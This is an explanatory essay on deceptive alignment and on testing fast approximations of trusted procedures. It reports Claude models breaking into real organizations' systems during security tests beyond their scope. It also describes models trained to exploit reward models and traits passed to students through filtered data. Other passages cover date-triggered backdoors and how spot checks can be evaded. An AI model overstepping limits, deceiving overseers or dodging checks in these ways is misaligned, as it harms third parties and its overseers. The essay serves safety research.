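A deceptively aligned model has more to do than an honest one, because it has to work out what training rewards, decide whether to go along with it, and watch for the moment to stop. Perhaps developers who already want a fast approximation could choose one so fast that it has no time for this extra work.

Christiano had proposed an idealized version of this hope in *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* (2018). He asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem to a given accuracy could be a daemon, and suspected that it could not. "Daemon" was an earlier word for an unwanted optimizer that arises inside a system. Here it means one that solves the problem only because doing so serves its own goals. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple logic gates without loops, and the number of gates is a rough measure of how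 much computation it does.

His intuition was that such a circuit would contain unnecessary gates. Suppose part of it uses complicated reasoning to answer the question "Should I predict well?" On the problem at hand, the answer is always yes. Replacing that part with a fixed "yes" would produce a circuit that solves the problem just as well with fewer gates, so the original can't have been the smallest. The new circuit's answer to that question also couldn't change later.

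This is hard to turn into a proof because "daemon" has no precise definition, and because the reasoning about whether to cooperate may not occupy a separate part of the circuit. In the extreme case, the circuit is cryptographically obfuscated, meaning it is scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can work out what its parts do. The natural way to prove the conjecture would be to give a procedure that trims any daemon, but no efficient procedure can do this for an obfuscated one.

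The obstacle rules out most of the obvious proofs, but it doesn't refute the conjecture. The conjecture only requires that a smaller circuit exist, whether or not anyone can find it.

Christiano thought the question had little practical importance in itself, because almost all real training also strongly favors simplicity, but he hoped that answering it would produce useful concepts. The following year, Hubinger and colleagues made a bolder conjecture that the smallest circuit for a problem can't be a mesa-optimizer of any kind.

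### The counter-argument from learning inside the circuit

Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argued that Christiano's conjecture is probably false. He first explained why a preference for short programs may be dangerous. A powerful search with a very simple objective can be a short program. Most simple objectives are not what the developers want, but many would give the search a reason to do well in training. So the shortest program that solves a hard enough task may well be deceptive. A deceptive program is slower than an honest one, however, because it spends time checking whether training is over.

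His counter-argument tries to bring the short, deceptive program back in through learning. It goes as follows.

1. Take a set of tasks such as "classify this image, given these labeled examples", with different examples each time. Suppose the smallest circuit that does well enough on average over the whole set is a learner. In each task it first searches for a good model, and then runs the model it has found.
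2. Suppose there is at least one task in the set for which the model it finds is deceptive.
3. Combine all the tasks into one. The combined task begins in a situation from one of the original tasks and never crosses into another. The rewards stay the same.
4. Doing well enough on the combined task is then the same requirement as doing well enough on average over the set. So the same circuit is the smallest for both.
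5. When the combined task begins in the bad situation, this circuit finds and runs a deceptive model. There is therefore a single task whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively.

The argument works because the fastest way to find a model doesn't usually find the fastest model. Suppose a quick search takes 10,000 operations and finds a model that needs 600, including 100 to decide whether to cooperate. A thorough search takes 50,000 operations and finds a model that needs 500. Pressure for speed applies to the total, which is 10,600 operations for the quick search and 50,500 for the thorough one, so it favors the quick search and doesn't remove the 100 wasted operations.

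The outer circuit is the smallest that solves the problem, so it contains no waste, but nothing makes its inner search look for the smallest circuits too. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee". If simple patterns explain most real data, a fast learner will tend to look for simple models, which brings back the danger of selecting for simplicity.

People who replace trusted procedures with small, fast networks might be somewhat reassured by the first step, because a narrow approximation doesn't have to learn new tasks as it runs. The counter-argument applies more directly to general models that learn from examples in their input.

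### Four challenges to the counter-argument

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned the first step. He argued that developers use machine learning because they don't know how to write a program that recognizes images. If they did, running that program would be faster than learning one each time. The smallest circuit is by definition chosen from all possible circuits, including those developers don't know how to write. It should therefore leave out the search and contain only the result, for the same reason that it would leave out deliberation about whether to cooperate.

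Hubinger replied that the results of the search would take too much space to store. A table of stored answers grows with every task added to the set, while a learner stays the same size. His example was finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex function. With enough functions in the set, he found it hard to see how anything could do much better than gradient descent. Shah agreed that a giant table would not be best in such cases, but still expected the best solution to be a collection of very good direct methods.

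This disagreement depends partly on what "fast" means. A circuit has to include every row of a table, even though it uses only one row at a time. An ordinary program can look up an entry in a sorted table of a million rows in about 20 steps. Shah's objection is therefore stronger for fast programs than for small circuits.

A commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out that the proof doesn't depend on the meaning of "deceptive" and would work for any other property. For example, if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks prints a prime number in one of them, there is a single task whose smallest circuit prints a prime number. The proof doesn't depend on the assumption that the circuit searches, either. It only shows that a question about sets of tasks is equivalent to one about single tasks. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general than he had made it look, and said he had included the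 details about search to make it plausible that a bad task exists.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the second step, which nobody has proved. Hubinger's result is best read as the conditional claim that if fast learning ever produces a deceptive model, selecting the smallest circuit gives no protection.

Another commenter had offered a counterexample, involving no learning, to the original conjecture. Suppose engineers look for the smallest circuit that predicts an opponent's moves in a series of games. To predict well, the circuit has to contain something that works like the opponent. That alone seems an unfair counterexample, because the engineers asked for a model of an adversary. So the commenter added that the later games will be different and that the opponent knows this. The opponent plays the early games to teach the engineers a winning reply that will be easy to exploit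 afterwards. The engineers win during training and lose later, even though their circuit is the smallest possible.

The example applies only if the process that the circuit imitates contains an adversary. The collision-avoidance table contains none, but a model of people's judgements is less secure because it may copy the motives of anyone whose judgements went into the training data.

Wei Dai, another participant, questioned the conjecture's scope, arguing that it makes sense for a small circuit to pursue useful shortcuts, as people do when they avoid pain, and that it would keep pursuing them after they stopped being useful. Christiano agreed that his argument plausibly covered only daemons that solve the problem as a means to something else. *Risks from Learned Optimization* makes a similar point about penalizing running time. The penalty makes mesa-optimizers less likely, but those that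 do arise are more likely to replace the intended objective with one that takes little computation.

Christiano later called Hubinger's argument "a reasonably convincing negative answer" to his question. He then asked whether the search for small circuits ever causes deception, or is always an "innocent bystander" that passes on a problem from somewhere else. In Hubinger's construction it is a bystander, because the deceptive model comes from the inner search. If this is always the case, penalizing computation might still give developers some protection, provided they could make any learning inside the model use the same penalty.

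### Mixing speed and simplicity

A prior is a bias in training toward some models over others before any data is used. A speed prior favors models that compute less, and a simplicity prior favors models with shorter descriptions. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) argues that a suitable mixture of the two would favor honesty. It compares three kinds of model that perform equally well in training.

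| Model | What it stores | What it must work out each time | Compared with the honest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | A good stand-in for the training objective | How to achieve it | |
| Simple and deceptive | The simplest possible objective | Why to cooperate, what training rewards, and how to achieve that | Shorter but slower |
| Fast and deceptive | Both objectives and a test for whether training is over | The result of the test, and how to achieve the objective it selects | Slightly longer and slightly slower |

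The fast deceptive model is slightly longer and slightly slower than the honest one. The simple deceptive model is shorter than the honest one but slower, so whether training favors it depends on the weight given to length versus speed. For example, if the honest model is 1,000 bits longer but saves a million steps on each input, training will favor the honest model as long as one extra bit counts for less than 1,000 extra steps.

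The post argues that storing a fact usually takes less computation than deriving it again, because deriving it means considering several wrong candidates first. This is an intuition, and the post asks others to test it. The "honest" model is also honest only in a limited sense, because its stand-in for the training objective could still misguide it in new situations. The argument also doesn't cover a model that picks up a bad objective early in training and then protects it.

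*Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (Colognese, 2022) makes a related case for speed priors. According to *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* (2022), its main conclusion is that developers should penalize the average amount of computation rather than the maximum. A limit on the maximum leaves spare computation on every input easier than the hardest one.

Most fast approximations have only the weaker kind of limit. Engineers usually fix a network's size before training it, and the network then does about the same amount of computation on every input, easy or hard. Training doesn't reward it for leaving capacity unused. A small network may have no room for elaborate planning, but nothing removes any extra reasoning that does fit.

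The extra reasoning might also be too small to matter. If deciding whether to cooperate took 10,000 operations in a network that uses each of 270 million parameters at least once per input, that decision would account for less than 0.004% of the computation. Carlsmith notes in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that the extra computation could be outweighed by the many other things that affect how training turns out.

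Stronger pressure for speed has drawbacks. Choosing the smallest network that fits the training data can give unusually poor results on new data, and it doesn't solve Hubinger's forwarding problem. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* describes James Lucassen's attempt to solve that problem with tree-shaped circuits, in which each gate can send its output to only one place. If such a circuit is as small as possible, so is each part that solves a subtask. But the circuit has to repeat a calculation every time it needs the result, which probably makes it useless for interesting problems. Little seems to have appeared on speed priors since 2022, and the forwarding problem remains unsolved.

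### Are there more ways to be deceptive than honest?

Many of these arguments assume that bad objectives greatly outnumber good ones. The general form, given in *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), is that if there are many more Xs than Ys in the space we are drawing from, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we will probably get an X.

Carlsmith applied this to "schemers", models that do well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power. There are more possible schemers than other models that do well, because nearly any long-term objective gives a schemer a reason to pass its training, while the other models need a fairly specific objective that itself leads to the right outputs. Carlsmith put more trust in a looser version of the argument, that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight.

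Belrose and Pope (2024) replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. Their example was a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. If every function that fits the 992 solved problems were equally likely, the network would get about one in 19,999 of the other problems right. But networks do learn to add numbers they haven't seen. Researchers have deliberately trained some networks that fit the training data and fail everywhere else, but ordinary training avoids them.

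In their view, the mistake is treating every possibility as equally likely just because nobody knows which is favored. The looser version contains the same mistake, but less explicitly. They concluded that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously in future AI systems was perhaps 0.1% or less.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answered that a sensible count must give simple possibilities more weight, and that such a count makes the right prediction about addition. In a 1,000-bit program, a rule that takes 100 bits to state leaves 900 bits free, so 2⁹⁰⁰ programs of that length implement it. A rule that takes 110 bits has only about a thousandth as many. Correct addition is a short rule, while a function that gives the right answers to 992 problems and unrelated answers to millions of others needs a very long description, so it gets very little weight.

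Scheming doesn't obviously have the same handicap. "Find out what training rewards, and do that for now" is a short rule that works with almost any final objective. Byrnes granted that scheming also requires the ability to plan and deceive, which most networks lack, but he argued that anyone worried about very capable AI has already assumed that ability. He agreed that counting provides negligible evidence of danger when a model lacks it. He also accepted that the extra computation is some evidence against scheming, though perhaps very little.

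This answers the comparison with addition, but it makes the conclusion depend on how much weight each possibility gets, and nobody knows how real training weighs one objective against another. Carlsmith complains that discussions of this subject are often vague about what "simplicity" means and how training selects for it.

A critic of counting arguments in the same discussion mentioned a video-game agent that learned to run to the right because the coin it was supposed to collect was always there. Moving the coin in about 2% of the training games was enough to make the agent go for the coin. Many strange objectives would also have fitted the new games, but training produced none of them. However, the agent could not have been a schemer, because it had no awareness that it was in training.

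Belrose and Pope also doubt that a trained model would have a separate objective that training could set to almost anything. They describe a hospital program that generates many surgical plans and picks the one that a learned classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. This program searches with an explicit objective. Searching harder would lead it to plans that the classifier rates incorrectly, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, but would not make it plot against lawyers.

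That example counts against inferring that a model schemes because it searches. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that a search would lead to coherent objectives, but they acknowledged that it was unclear whether this was true. The example is less reassuring about safety, because the patient still doesn't get the operation. The search has turned an ordinary classifier error into a serious failure, much as best-of-*n* sampling does with errors in a reward model.

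Carlsmith's estimate was about 25%, some 250 times as high as Belrose and Pope's. Part of the gap arises because they were answering different questions. His estimate is for a model that is somewhat better than people at its tasks, pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, and has been trained on long and varied real-world tasks. Collision-avoidance and chess networks are very different from such a model, so even someone who accepts the 25% has little reason to suspect them of scheming.

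## What has been found inside trained networks and distilled models?

Researchers have not settled in theory what training tends to produce, but they can examine existing networks. They can check whether a network searches, whether it has aims that differ from its training objective, and whether a student model picks up unintended traits from its teacher. Each question needs its own evidence, because a network could search for exactly what its developers want, or inherit an unwanted trait without searching.

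### A network that learned to plan

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each box sits on a target. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In 2019 Guez and colleagues trained a network with only rewards to play Sokoban, without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. It solved more puzzles when they made it wait a few steps before its first move, which suggested, but didn't prove, that it used the time to plan.

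Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for plans in a network of the same design in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They used linear probes to examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it runs. A linear probe is a simple classifier that can read off information the network has already worked out but can compute little itself. For each square on the board, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off that square, if at all. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it.

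Each probe received only the activations for a single square, yet it did far better than a similar probe given the board itself. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the agent had to wait before moving.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also edited the activations. They built puzzles with a short route and a long route, and the agent normally took the short one. Then they added the probe's signal for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its signal for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases when the choice concerned its own path, depending on which of the network's three layers they edited, and in 56% to 81% when it concerned a box's path. Random edits of a similar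 size worked in at most 34% of cases.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports similar tests on harder puzzles. A probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Editing the activations redirected a box as intended about half the time. Some of the failures were edits that would have left a box stuck. The success rate was 82.5% when the researchers tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box.

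The agent sometimes walked in circles before a push it couldn't undo. The decoded plan changed 60% faster while it circled than at other times, so the circling probably gives the network extra time to compute.

### How the learned algorithm works

The 2024 study defined search as generating several plans, predicting how each would turn out, and picking the one with the highest value. It found no sign that the network gave each plan a value, and concluded with low confidence that the network did not search in this sense.

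In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out much of the algorithm from the same network's weights. The network's memory has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that matches the board, and 59 of them hold the plan. In a typical one, a high number on a square means that a box on that square will go right. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the network's solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by only 10.5%.

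The network builds its plan as follows.

1. It marks possible first moves beside each box and possible last moves beside each target.
2. Small patterns of weights extend these marks a few squares at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They favor going straight over turning.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same patterns of weights carry these back along the path, which erases dead ends and lets another route grow.
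4. If two routes leave a square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

The researchers tested this account by using it to change what the network could do. They had trained the network only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 puzzle after they made the path-extending weights 1.4 times as large so that longer paths stayed stable. They found the same main mechanisms in four more networks they trained separately.

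Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer and say it settles whether such agents exist. The network compares pieces of routes where they meet and never seems to score whole plans, which may be why the earlier study found no values. So it fits the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization* only if the numbers in its channels count as an objective, which is a reasonable reading but stretches the definition.

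Jenner and colleagues reported evidence in 2024 that a chess network also represents future moves internally and relies on them in some positions. That network, like KataGo's, learns partly by imitating its own search.

### Why planning is not yet a malign aim

The Sokoban network's preferences do differ slightly from its training reward. Training deducted 0.1 points per step, so shorter solutions scored higher, but the channels that hold the plan contain no such penalty. The network usually takes the shorter route only because a short path connects a box to a target sooner and then suppresses competing paths. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

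This is a small example of the mismatch that Hubinger and colleagues predicted, but it wastes only a few steps. The network still plans to put boxes on targets, as its developers wanted.

A malign failure would require the network to plan for something its users don't want. Deceptive alignment is even less plausible here, because the network sees only pictures of a puzzle. The researchers couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels, so their description is incomplete, but nothing in it suggests an aim beyond the game.

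### Audits of planted objectives

Nobody has a comparably complete description of a large language model. Researchers have tested whether an audit could uncover a hidden aim in one by planting aims and asking other people to look for them.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. They first trained it on invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited others it had only read about, which suggests it had learned a general objective and not just a set of specific behaviors.

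Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, tried prompts designed to reveal the objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into parts that are easier to interpret.

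The result is encouraging for developers, who have this kind of access to their own models. However, the training data included documents that nearly stated the objective, and there would be no such documents for an aim that arose by accident.

### Bad behavior that nobody planted

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that language models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, used the same method on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They also trained a comparison model on the same code, but with requests that explicitly asked for insecure code for educational purposes. That model stayed aligned, so the insecure code alone doesn't explain the change. The researchers had chosen bad training data on purpose,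 but they had not trained the model to give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

Some incidents in 2026 involved no such training. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but it judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and carried on recklessly.

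In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organizations.

These models seem to have been pursuing the task they were given, so the incidents are poor evidence of a secret aim. The incidents also don't look like benign failures, because breaking into a real system takes skill. The harm came from models working competently on an assigned goal without enough regard for its limits.

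It is hard to say how common such behavior is. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four break-ins. The scan missed the fourth because it left out some transcripts from tests with internet access. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. But that scan began by looking for signs of internet access, so it provides little evidence about misbehavior that doesn't involve the internet.

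### How much reassurance comes from limited ability

Anthropic also publishes its own estimates of the risk. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that misaligned actions by the models deployed in summer 2025 could contribute substantially to a catastrophe, and rated it very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk from misalignment as low. Anthropic argued that the models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and that severe misalignment across many situations was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

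METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

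The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted it, but did neither.

If a model is considered safe because its abilities are limited, that judgment has to be rechecked for each more capable model. It stays valid much longer for a narrow approximation, such as a collision-avoidance network.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

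A student can also acquire a bad trait from its teacher, even if the training data shows no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning.

The main experiment in "Subliminal Learning" used a small version of GPT-4.1 as the teacher. The researchers told it that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They generated 30,000 responses, removed any that weren't properly formatted lists of numbers, and kept 10,000 of the rest. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on these lists. The student named the owl as its favorite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterward. Students trained on numbers from a teacher that hadn't been told it loved owls showed no comparable change.

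The researchers repeated the experiment with the GPT-4.1 model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, this time also removing 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning for school math problems. The researchers discarded 56% of its responses, removing every wrong answer and anything that another model judged even slightly suspect.

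| Teacher | Data after filtering | Trait measured in the student | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to love owls | Lists of numbers | Names the owl as its favorite animal | 12% | Over 60% |
| Misaligned | Lists of numbers | Gives misaligned answers | 0% | About 10% |
| Misaligned | Correct math reasoning | Gives misaligned answers | About 0% | About 8% |

The misaligned answers included recommendations of murder in reply to neutral prompts such as "hey I feel bored". Students of well-behaved teachers gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time.

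Several findings count against the possibility that the filters missed subtle references to the trait. Neither people nor language models could reliably find any in the filtered data. Putting the same data in a model's prompt, without training on it, had no effect. The trait also usually failed to pass to a different model, although a hidden reference to owls should mean much the same to any model.

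### Why the starting model matters

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were the only pair of different models that passed traits to each other, and they reportedly started from the same initial parameters. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why a shared starting point matters.

Suppose the teacher and student start with identical parameters, and training then changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. Let *J* describe how a model's outputs on the student's training inputs respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs on those inputs now differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is a positive step size. The overlap between the two changes is

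Δ · η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = η‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0.

The overlap can't be negative, whatever the inputs, and it is zero only if the teacher's change had no effect on its outputs for those inputs. So if the change made the teacher slightly better at some task, copying the teacher on unrelated inputs will generally make the student slightly better at it too. The argument holds only if the two models start with the same parameters, because otherwise the same change in parameters could have quite different effects in each.

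An experiment demonstrated this with small networks that recognize handwritten digits. The teacher had some extra outputs that played no part in its training. A student learned to copy only those extra outputs, on random inputs that contained no digits. The student could still recognize digits with high accuracy, provided it had started from the teacher's initial parameters or had first learned to behave like the teacher's starting network.

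The theorem covers only a single small step and doesn't give the size of the effect. It also assumes that training changed the teacher's parameters, whereas the owl teacher had only been given an instruction.

### Replications and a proposed mechanism

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism that covers teachers of this kind in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior in a particular way. They found that an instruction to love an animal works much like adding such a vector. The instruction slightly changes everything the teacher writes, including numbers, and the student learns a similar vector because that helps it predict the teacher's output.

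Removing the vector from the teacher as it generated numbers kept almost all of the preference from reaching the student. Adding the vector to a teacher with no instruction passed the preference on. The mechanism also explains why some traits fail to transfer. For four of the 16 animals tested, adding the vector never made the model prefer the animal, and students didn't pick up those preferences either.

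In these experiments, subliminal learning appeared only with low-rank training, which uses fewer computing resources by restricting how a model's weights can change, and an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each parameter. With plain gradient descent, a few very large updates obscured the signal. A tendency that the theorem guarantees can therefore be too weak to matter in practice.

Two replications from September 2026 also found that the effect varies. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the effect in the open models Qwen and Gemma but found almost none in a third, Ministral. Training Qwen on number lists from a teacher that preferred Donald Trump raised the rate at which it named him as its favorite politician from about 0.06% to 78%. But some animals became less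 popular after training that should have favored them. Chess moves transmitted preferences less well than numbers did, perhaps partly because many of the moves were illegal.

They also trained a simple classifier to tell lists written by a teacher with a preference from ordinary lists. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A developer who inspected the data this way would have found almost nothing.

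*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho et al., 2026) measured smaller effects in five open models. Training on math reasoning raised the student's probability of naming the teacher's animal by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The probability sometimes rose sharply during training and then fell again, so a test of the finished student could miss the increase.

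Penalizing the student for moving away from its original behavior, most heavily early in training, reduced the average rise to 0.85 points. The students kept most of their improvement at math, gaining 22.2 percentage points compared with 23.0 without the penalty. One model, Llama, lost about 7 points of its gain.

### What else a student may have copied

In the math experiment, every example the student learned from had a correct answer. A developer who checked the student against its teacher on more math problems could have found close agreement and still missed the misaligned answers, because agreement on one kind of data is weak evidence of what else the student copied.

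How much this matters for a particular approximation depends on the model the student started from. Stockfish and the collision-avoidance table can't pass on traits in this way, because Stockfish is not a copy of the chess network that imitates it and the table is not a neural network. The risk is greater in amplification, where the teacher includes copies of the student. If those copies have a bad trait, the next model may inherit it even if it is trained only on their correct answers.

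Starting the student from an unrelated model would block most of the transfer seen so far. That protection could weaken if developers first train the new model to imitate the old one closely, because Cloud and colleagues found that digit-classifying networks with matching behavior could also pass on what they had learned.

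## How much can testing against the slow procedure show?

Anyone who still has the trusted procedure can test an approximation by running both on the same inputs and comparing their answers. Each comparison requires running the slow procedure, so testers need to know how much a limited number of comparisons can show.

### Random comparisons

Suppose the approximation and the slow procedure disagree on a fraction *q* of the inputs the approximation will receive in use, and testers compare the two on *n* of those inputs, drawn at random. The chance of seeing no disagreement is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *qn* is about 3. If the testers see no disagreement in *n* comparisons, they can therefore be 95% confident that *q* is below about 3/*n*.

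Three hundred clean comparisons rule out an error rate of 1%, but ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million. That many comparisons would take 35 days of computing if the trusted procedure runs in one second per input, or about 125 years of full-time work if the procedure is a person needing five minutes for each judgement.

In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), Hubinger works out how likely a model is to fail in use after passing all its tests. Suppose a model has passed *m* tests and will make *n* decisions in use, and that every error rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely beforehand. The chance of at least one error in use is then

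*n* / (*m* + *n* + 1).

If the approximation passes as many tests as it will later make decisions, the chance that it fails on at least one of those decisions is still about one half. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 99 tests per decision, and letting the trusted procedure make the decisions would be far less work. A more optimistic starting assumption lowers the estimated chance of failure, but then some of the confidence comes from the assumption.

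The odds also improve if users can survive a few errors. With nine tests per decision, the chance of at least one error is about 10%, but the chance of two or more is about 1%.

Random testing limits even a component that chooses its errors, as long as it can't tell tests from real use and so has to fail at random. With as many tests as decisions, it has at most a 25% chance of passing every test and then failing at least once in use. With 99 tests per decision, that chance is below 0.4%.

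That condition is hard to meet. *Low probability estimation* reports an example from the ARC researcher Jacob Hilton, in which a model behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers could fake the date, but only if they thought to. Benign failures can also depend on the date, because the inputs in 2032 may include kinds that nobody had seen at the time of testing.

### Spot checks in use

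Testers can avoid the problem of unrepresentative inputs by continuing to compare answers once the approximation is in use. If they compare each output with probability *p*, they catch at least one of *k* bad outputs with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

| Share of outputs checked | 1 bad output | 10 bad outputs | 100 bad outputs | 300 bad outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
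| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 95% | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Checking 1% of outputs is enough in many low-stakes settings. The first bad output that testers catch will be, on average, the hundredth, and developers can then retrain the model. The 99 before it do little harm if each is only an unhelpful chess tip. The approximation still saves almost all of the time that the slow procedure would take.

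If a single bad output can cause a collision, checking a random 1% of outputs against the slow procedure will miss that output 99% of the time. Catching it with 95% probability requires running the slow procedure on 95% of outputs, which saves almost no computation. The check also has to finish before anyone acts on the output, or it can't prevent the collision.

People can test more effectively if they know which decisions are critical. In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions, 100 of them critical, a random 1% check covers about one critical decision on average. The same 100 runs of the slow procedure could cover all of them. This doesn't help if nobody can recognize a critical decision in advance, or if the critical decisions are the ones that can't wait for the slow procedure. For some tasks, checking an answer also takes much less work than computing it again.

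Random checks have to be unpredictable as well. An attacker who knows which outputs the testers will check can simply leave those alone.

### Searching for failures

Most randomly chosen test inputs are easy for the approximation to handle. Testers can instead search for inputs that are likely to make it fail, and developers can then train it on those inputs, which is called adversarial training.

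*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment at Redwood Research with a system built to continue stories without injuring the characters. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. A classifier with 304 million parameters then rejected the sentence if it seemed to add an injury. The trusted procedure was the judgement of human labelers, who could read tens of thousands of passages but not hundreds of millions. The researchers treated any injury the classifier let through as a catastrophe.

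They trained a first classifier on 166,210 labeled passages and then attacked it in three rounds, retraining it each time:

1. Contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but that the classifier scored as safe.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

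The classifier scored each passage from 0 to 1, and the final system rejected anything above about 0.002. The researchers picked the strictest threshold at which people still liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones. At that threshold, the classifier also rejected about a quarter of harmless passages. This was a minor problem because the language model could propose another sentence, but a collision-avoidance system can't reject a quarter of its good advice.

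The researchers then had people label 100,033 ordinary passages, of which 2,447 contained injuries. The first and last classifiers each missed two injuries, so random testing on this scale couldn't show whether adversarial training had helped.

The time that contractors needed to find a failure did show a difference.

| Method of attack | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
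|---|---|---|
| With the rewriting tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Ziegler and colleagues report in their conference abstract that the time needed to find a failure without the tool tripled, but the times in their full paper give a factor of 2.2. In either case, someone with the tool could still find a failure in under half an hour.

The remaining failures were somewhat milder. The first classifier had let through a passage in which a character had lost a hand, while the worst of ten sampled failures from the last classifier only hinted that someone's father had died. However, the researchers found more blatant failures than the contractors did with the same tool. The time to find a failure therefore depends on who is looking, and a long search that finds none may only mean the searchers weren't very good.

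Repairing known failures has become much easier since then. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents reduce ten kinds of failure in a language model, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor, and kept improving its scores on public safety benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

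People already knew how to measure these failures, and a better benchmark score is still an average. Someone has to find a new kind of failure before an agent can remove it through training. The repeated attacks on the Go program KataGo suggest that a repaired system may still fail in other ways.

### Estimating failures too rare to find

Some possible triggers for failure, such as the factors of RSA-2048, are easy to recognize but almost impossible for testers to produce. Hubinger develops a proposal by Christiano for handling these cases. The tester only has to describe a kind of situation, and an overseer estimates how likely the model would be to misbehave in it. ARC is trying to make such estimates from a network's internal workings.

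ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of why this might be possible. Suppose a failure happens only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. The failure then happens once in 10¹⁸ inputs, so observing it would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the three rates separately takes about three million. The difficulty is knowing that the conditions are independent.

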